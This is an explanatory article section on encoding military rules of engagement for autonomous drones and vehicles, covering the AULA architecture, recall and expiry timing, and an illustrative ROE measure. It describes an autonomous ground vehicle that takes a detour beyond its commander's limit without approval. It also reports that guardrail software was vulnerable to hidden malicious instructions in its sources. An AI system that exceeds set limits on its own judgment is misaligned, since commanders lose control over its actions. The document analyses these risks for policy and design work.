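Blycha and colleagues use a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, to show how the hardware would work. An autonomous drone searches alpine terrain for people who need rescue, and its planners expect the mountains to block the radio link.

A planner writes the mission in the usual format for an operation order. Selected paragraphs also include a programmable clause that states a condition, the permitted or forbidden act, and any notice the drone must give. An officer's approval puts the plan into force and records who set its limits. Before launch, the control plane sends four "edge" clauses to the drone's chip and keeps two "cloud" clauses.

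In the air, the chip checks each manoeuvre against the edge clauses and blocks any that falls outside them, with or without a link. When contact returns, the drone sends its records to the control plane, which checks them against the cloud clauses. If headquarters has cancelled the mission, the cancellation arrives at the same time and the chip stops the drone from acting under the plan. If contact does not return, the authority expires at the limits set in the plan.

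The cloud clauses can detect a breach during the blackout but cannot prevent it, so rules against anything the drone must never do belong on the chip. The expiry time is the only sure way to recall a drone that nobody can reach. If the drone's authority lasts 60 minutes and headquarters cancels the mission after 10, the drone could keep searching for another 50 minutes. A shorter limit would reduce this delay but also make the drone abandon more searches in valleys without a signal.

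A chip that blocked every manoeuvre when the authority ran out could make the drone crash. The plan therefore needs a separate permission to fly home or land, which must last longer than the permission to search.

A rescue drone does not have to recognise hostile intent or weigh civilian deaths, so the exercise avoids the hardest terms in ROE. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

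### How much of AULA exists

By November 2026 most of the military design existed only on paper:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Format for registry records | Defined with existing open data standards |
| Protocol for proving a system's authority to another organisation | Outlined, without a detailed specification |
| Verdicts and the permission ceiling | Described in prose, without formal proofs or a full threat model |
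| Enforcement on a chip | Subject of a provisional patent application by a company, LexChip |
| The architecture as a whole | In simulation on a supercomputer, with no results reported |

Blycha and colleagues say that AULA prevents certain failures, but they describe these statements as "design claims". They have not yet reported how long the interlock delays each action, and that delay would matter a great deal in a weapon.

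The best evidence cited for AULA comes from other researchers, at Flinders University in Australia, who put fixed software around language models that give public-sector advice. In one study, the software narrowed the largest gap in refusal rates among ten models from 95.9 percentage points to 21.9. This supports keeping rules outside the model, as AULA does. But one of the studies excludes agents that act on their own from its recommendations.

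The same research found that the software was more vulnerable than ordinary retrieval to malicious instructions hidden in its sources when it presented every source in its registry as authoritative. An extra integrity check fixed the affected cases. The danger applies directly to ROE, because the software would wrongly trust a forged amendment to a profile in the same way.

### A vehicle that exceeds its limit

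Many armed forces, including NATO's, officially follow mission command. Commanders explain the purpose of an operation and the result they want, and trust subordinates to work out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to machines. It argues that close human control of every action wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when an enemy jams the communications link.

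One proposal uses the fictional example of an unmanned ground vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered track. The commander's order puts concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation from the route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander "with a recommendation".

Dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander wanted to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

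Hepworth and colleagues treat this as good mission command. Chip enforcement could have produced a much worse result. If the 5 per cent limit had been a hard clause, the vehicle, unable to request permission, would have waited at the tree with a dying soldier on board.

The order is unclear on two points. It requires the vehicle to notify the commander but does not expressly require it to wait for an answer, although Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as originally unapproved. It is also unclear whether the earlier slowdown counts towards the 5 per cent. A human driver would probably settle both points by thinking about the casualty, but a program must either be given the answers before the vehicle leaves or understand the order's purpose well enough to work them out.

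Following an earlier assessment, Hepworth and colleagues conclude that mutual trust, in the human sense, does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding, commander's intent and initiative apply only in part. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle's tested behaviour but shares no experience or beliefs with it. The risk that the vehicle misinterprets the commander's intent grows as its surroundings become more complex.

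AULA's alternative is to write the judgement down beforehand. A clause could allow detours of up to 10 per cent if contact fails and the casualty is stable. Devitt, to whom Hepworth and colleagues trace the term "meaningful human command", made a similar proposal earlier. It used directives that set out in advance what a system may do in a range of situations, modelled on the instructions patients leave about their medical care. NATO's dormant measures do much the same for forces. All of these work better for events planners can foresee, such as blocked tracks, than for surprises.

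The example also involves a limit that the commander set and could therefore waive. A commander can't waive ROE received from the Council. If the detour had crossed an area that an ROE measure closed to the force, the commander could not have approved it afterwards, however well it served the mission. A vehicle that relaxed limits to serve the intent would have to distinguish the commander's own limits from those set by a higher authority. Each limit in a machine-readable order therefore needs a field for the authority that may relax it. This would allow initiative on routes and speeds without allowing a weapon to override a ban on firing.

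### Official programmes

As of late 2026, no NATO or national programme that encodes ROE for autonomous systems appears to be public. One may still exist within a classified project or a technical standard.

Published policy mostly makes people responsible for complying with ROE. The US directive on autonomous weapons (reproduced in Scharre, 2023) requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the applicable ROE. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but Blycha and colleagues found no public sign of one by November. Britain similarly stated in a 2018 working paper that any new weapon must let operators comply with ROE set by humans, according to C4ISRNET. NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a study of meaningful human control in January 2026, GovConExec reported.

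The nearest technical programme is the US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of common interfaces that lets autonomy software from different companies run on different aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that the Air Force validated the architecture in February. That month, software from Collins Aerospace flew an uncrewed aircraft for four hours on high-level commands from a person on the ground. In a separate demonstration in April, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy software mid-flight.

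These tests covered flying and data exchange, not compliance with encoded ROE. They do suggest that if an aircraft can change its autonomy software in the air, the encoded profile has to sit outside that software. Otherwise, each switch could change how the rules are interpreted.

European manufacturers already build some limits into their systems that resemble rules-of-engagement measures. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026) describes options such as geographical boundaries, automatic aborts when the data link weakens, and a second confirmation before an engagement in a high-risk area. NATO's principles on military AI set no binding limits on autonomy. When a European system with strict human overrides joins a NATO force that allows more autonomy, it is unclear which standard governs an engagement.

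*Policy Cards* (2025) comes closer to a machine-readable profile. It includes a rules file for an assistant that plans coalition drone missions. The file prohibits autonomous use of physical force, refers the choice of targets to a person and logs every override. The example is meant to show that the format can hold the ROE of several countries. But the example's main rule is a complete ban, which is much easier to encode than a permission that depends on hostile intent.

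Allies may need a common format soon. The Australian, British and American navies have shown in exercises that they can control one another's autonomous craft. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026) that no current effort gives coalition forces a clear statement of when each ally's machines may engage. He wants allies to publish "national authority profiles" that list the levels of engagement their systems may use, the conditions that require human review, and the means of recall. Publishing the profiles would conflict with the secrecy of ROE, and an opponent could plan provocations that stay just below each threshold. Sharing them only among allies would keep most of the benefit.

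### A measure for an autonomous system

A measure could combine a permission for commanders with limits for the machine. The following is an illustration, with blanks in the style of the Sanremo Handbook:

```
ILLUSTRATION ONLY: not taken from any catalogue

Rule X1 permits the use of a specified system and software version to attack a specified type of military radar within a specified area and between specified times, provided that a specified officer has confirmed the individual target within the previous specified number of minutes.

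Notes
  a. X1 permits the means. The attack also needs authority
     under the measures on attack.
  b. If contact fails, the system may attack only targets with
     a confirmation that has not expired.
  c. X1 lapses if the software changes.
  d. Only (SPECIFY authority) may relax these limits.
```

The commander of a NATO operation would request X1 after the country that owns the system had completed its legal review of the weapon. The Council would grant or refuse the request through the usual approval chain, and the commander would implement X1 if it was granted. The Council could revoke X1 for the whole force, commanders could suspend it for their own units, and the owning country could withdraw the system. The named officer could cancel a single confirmation.

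The system can check the area, the times, the software version and the age of the confirmation. It has to recognise the radar from sensor data, which may be wrong. The officer has to judge whether the attack is lawful, including whether anyone is in the workshop next door.

Suppose a confirmation lasts 10 minutes. The officer confirms a radar at 01:15, contact fails at 01:20, and the Council revokes X1 at 01:21. The system can't receive the revocation, so it may still attack until 01:25. Whoever fills in the last blank of X1 therefore also decides how long the weapon may keep attacking after the Council revokes the rule if contact fails.
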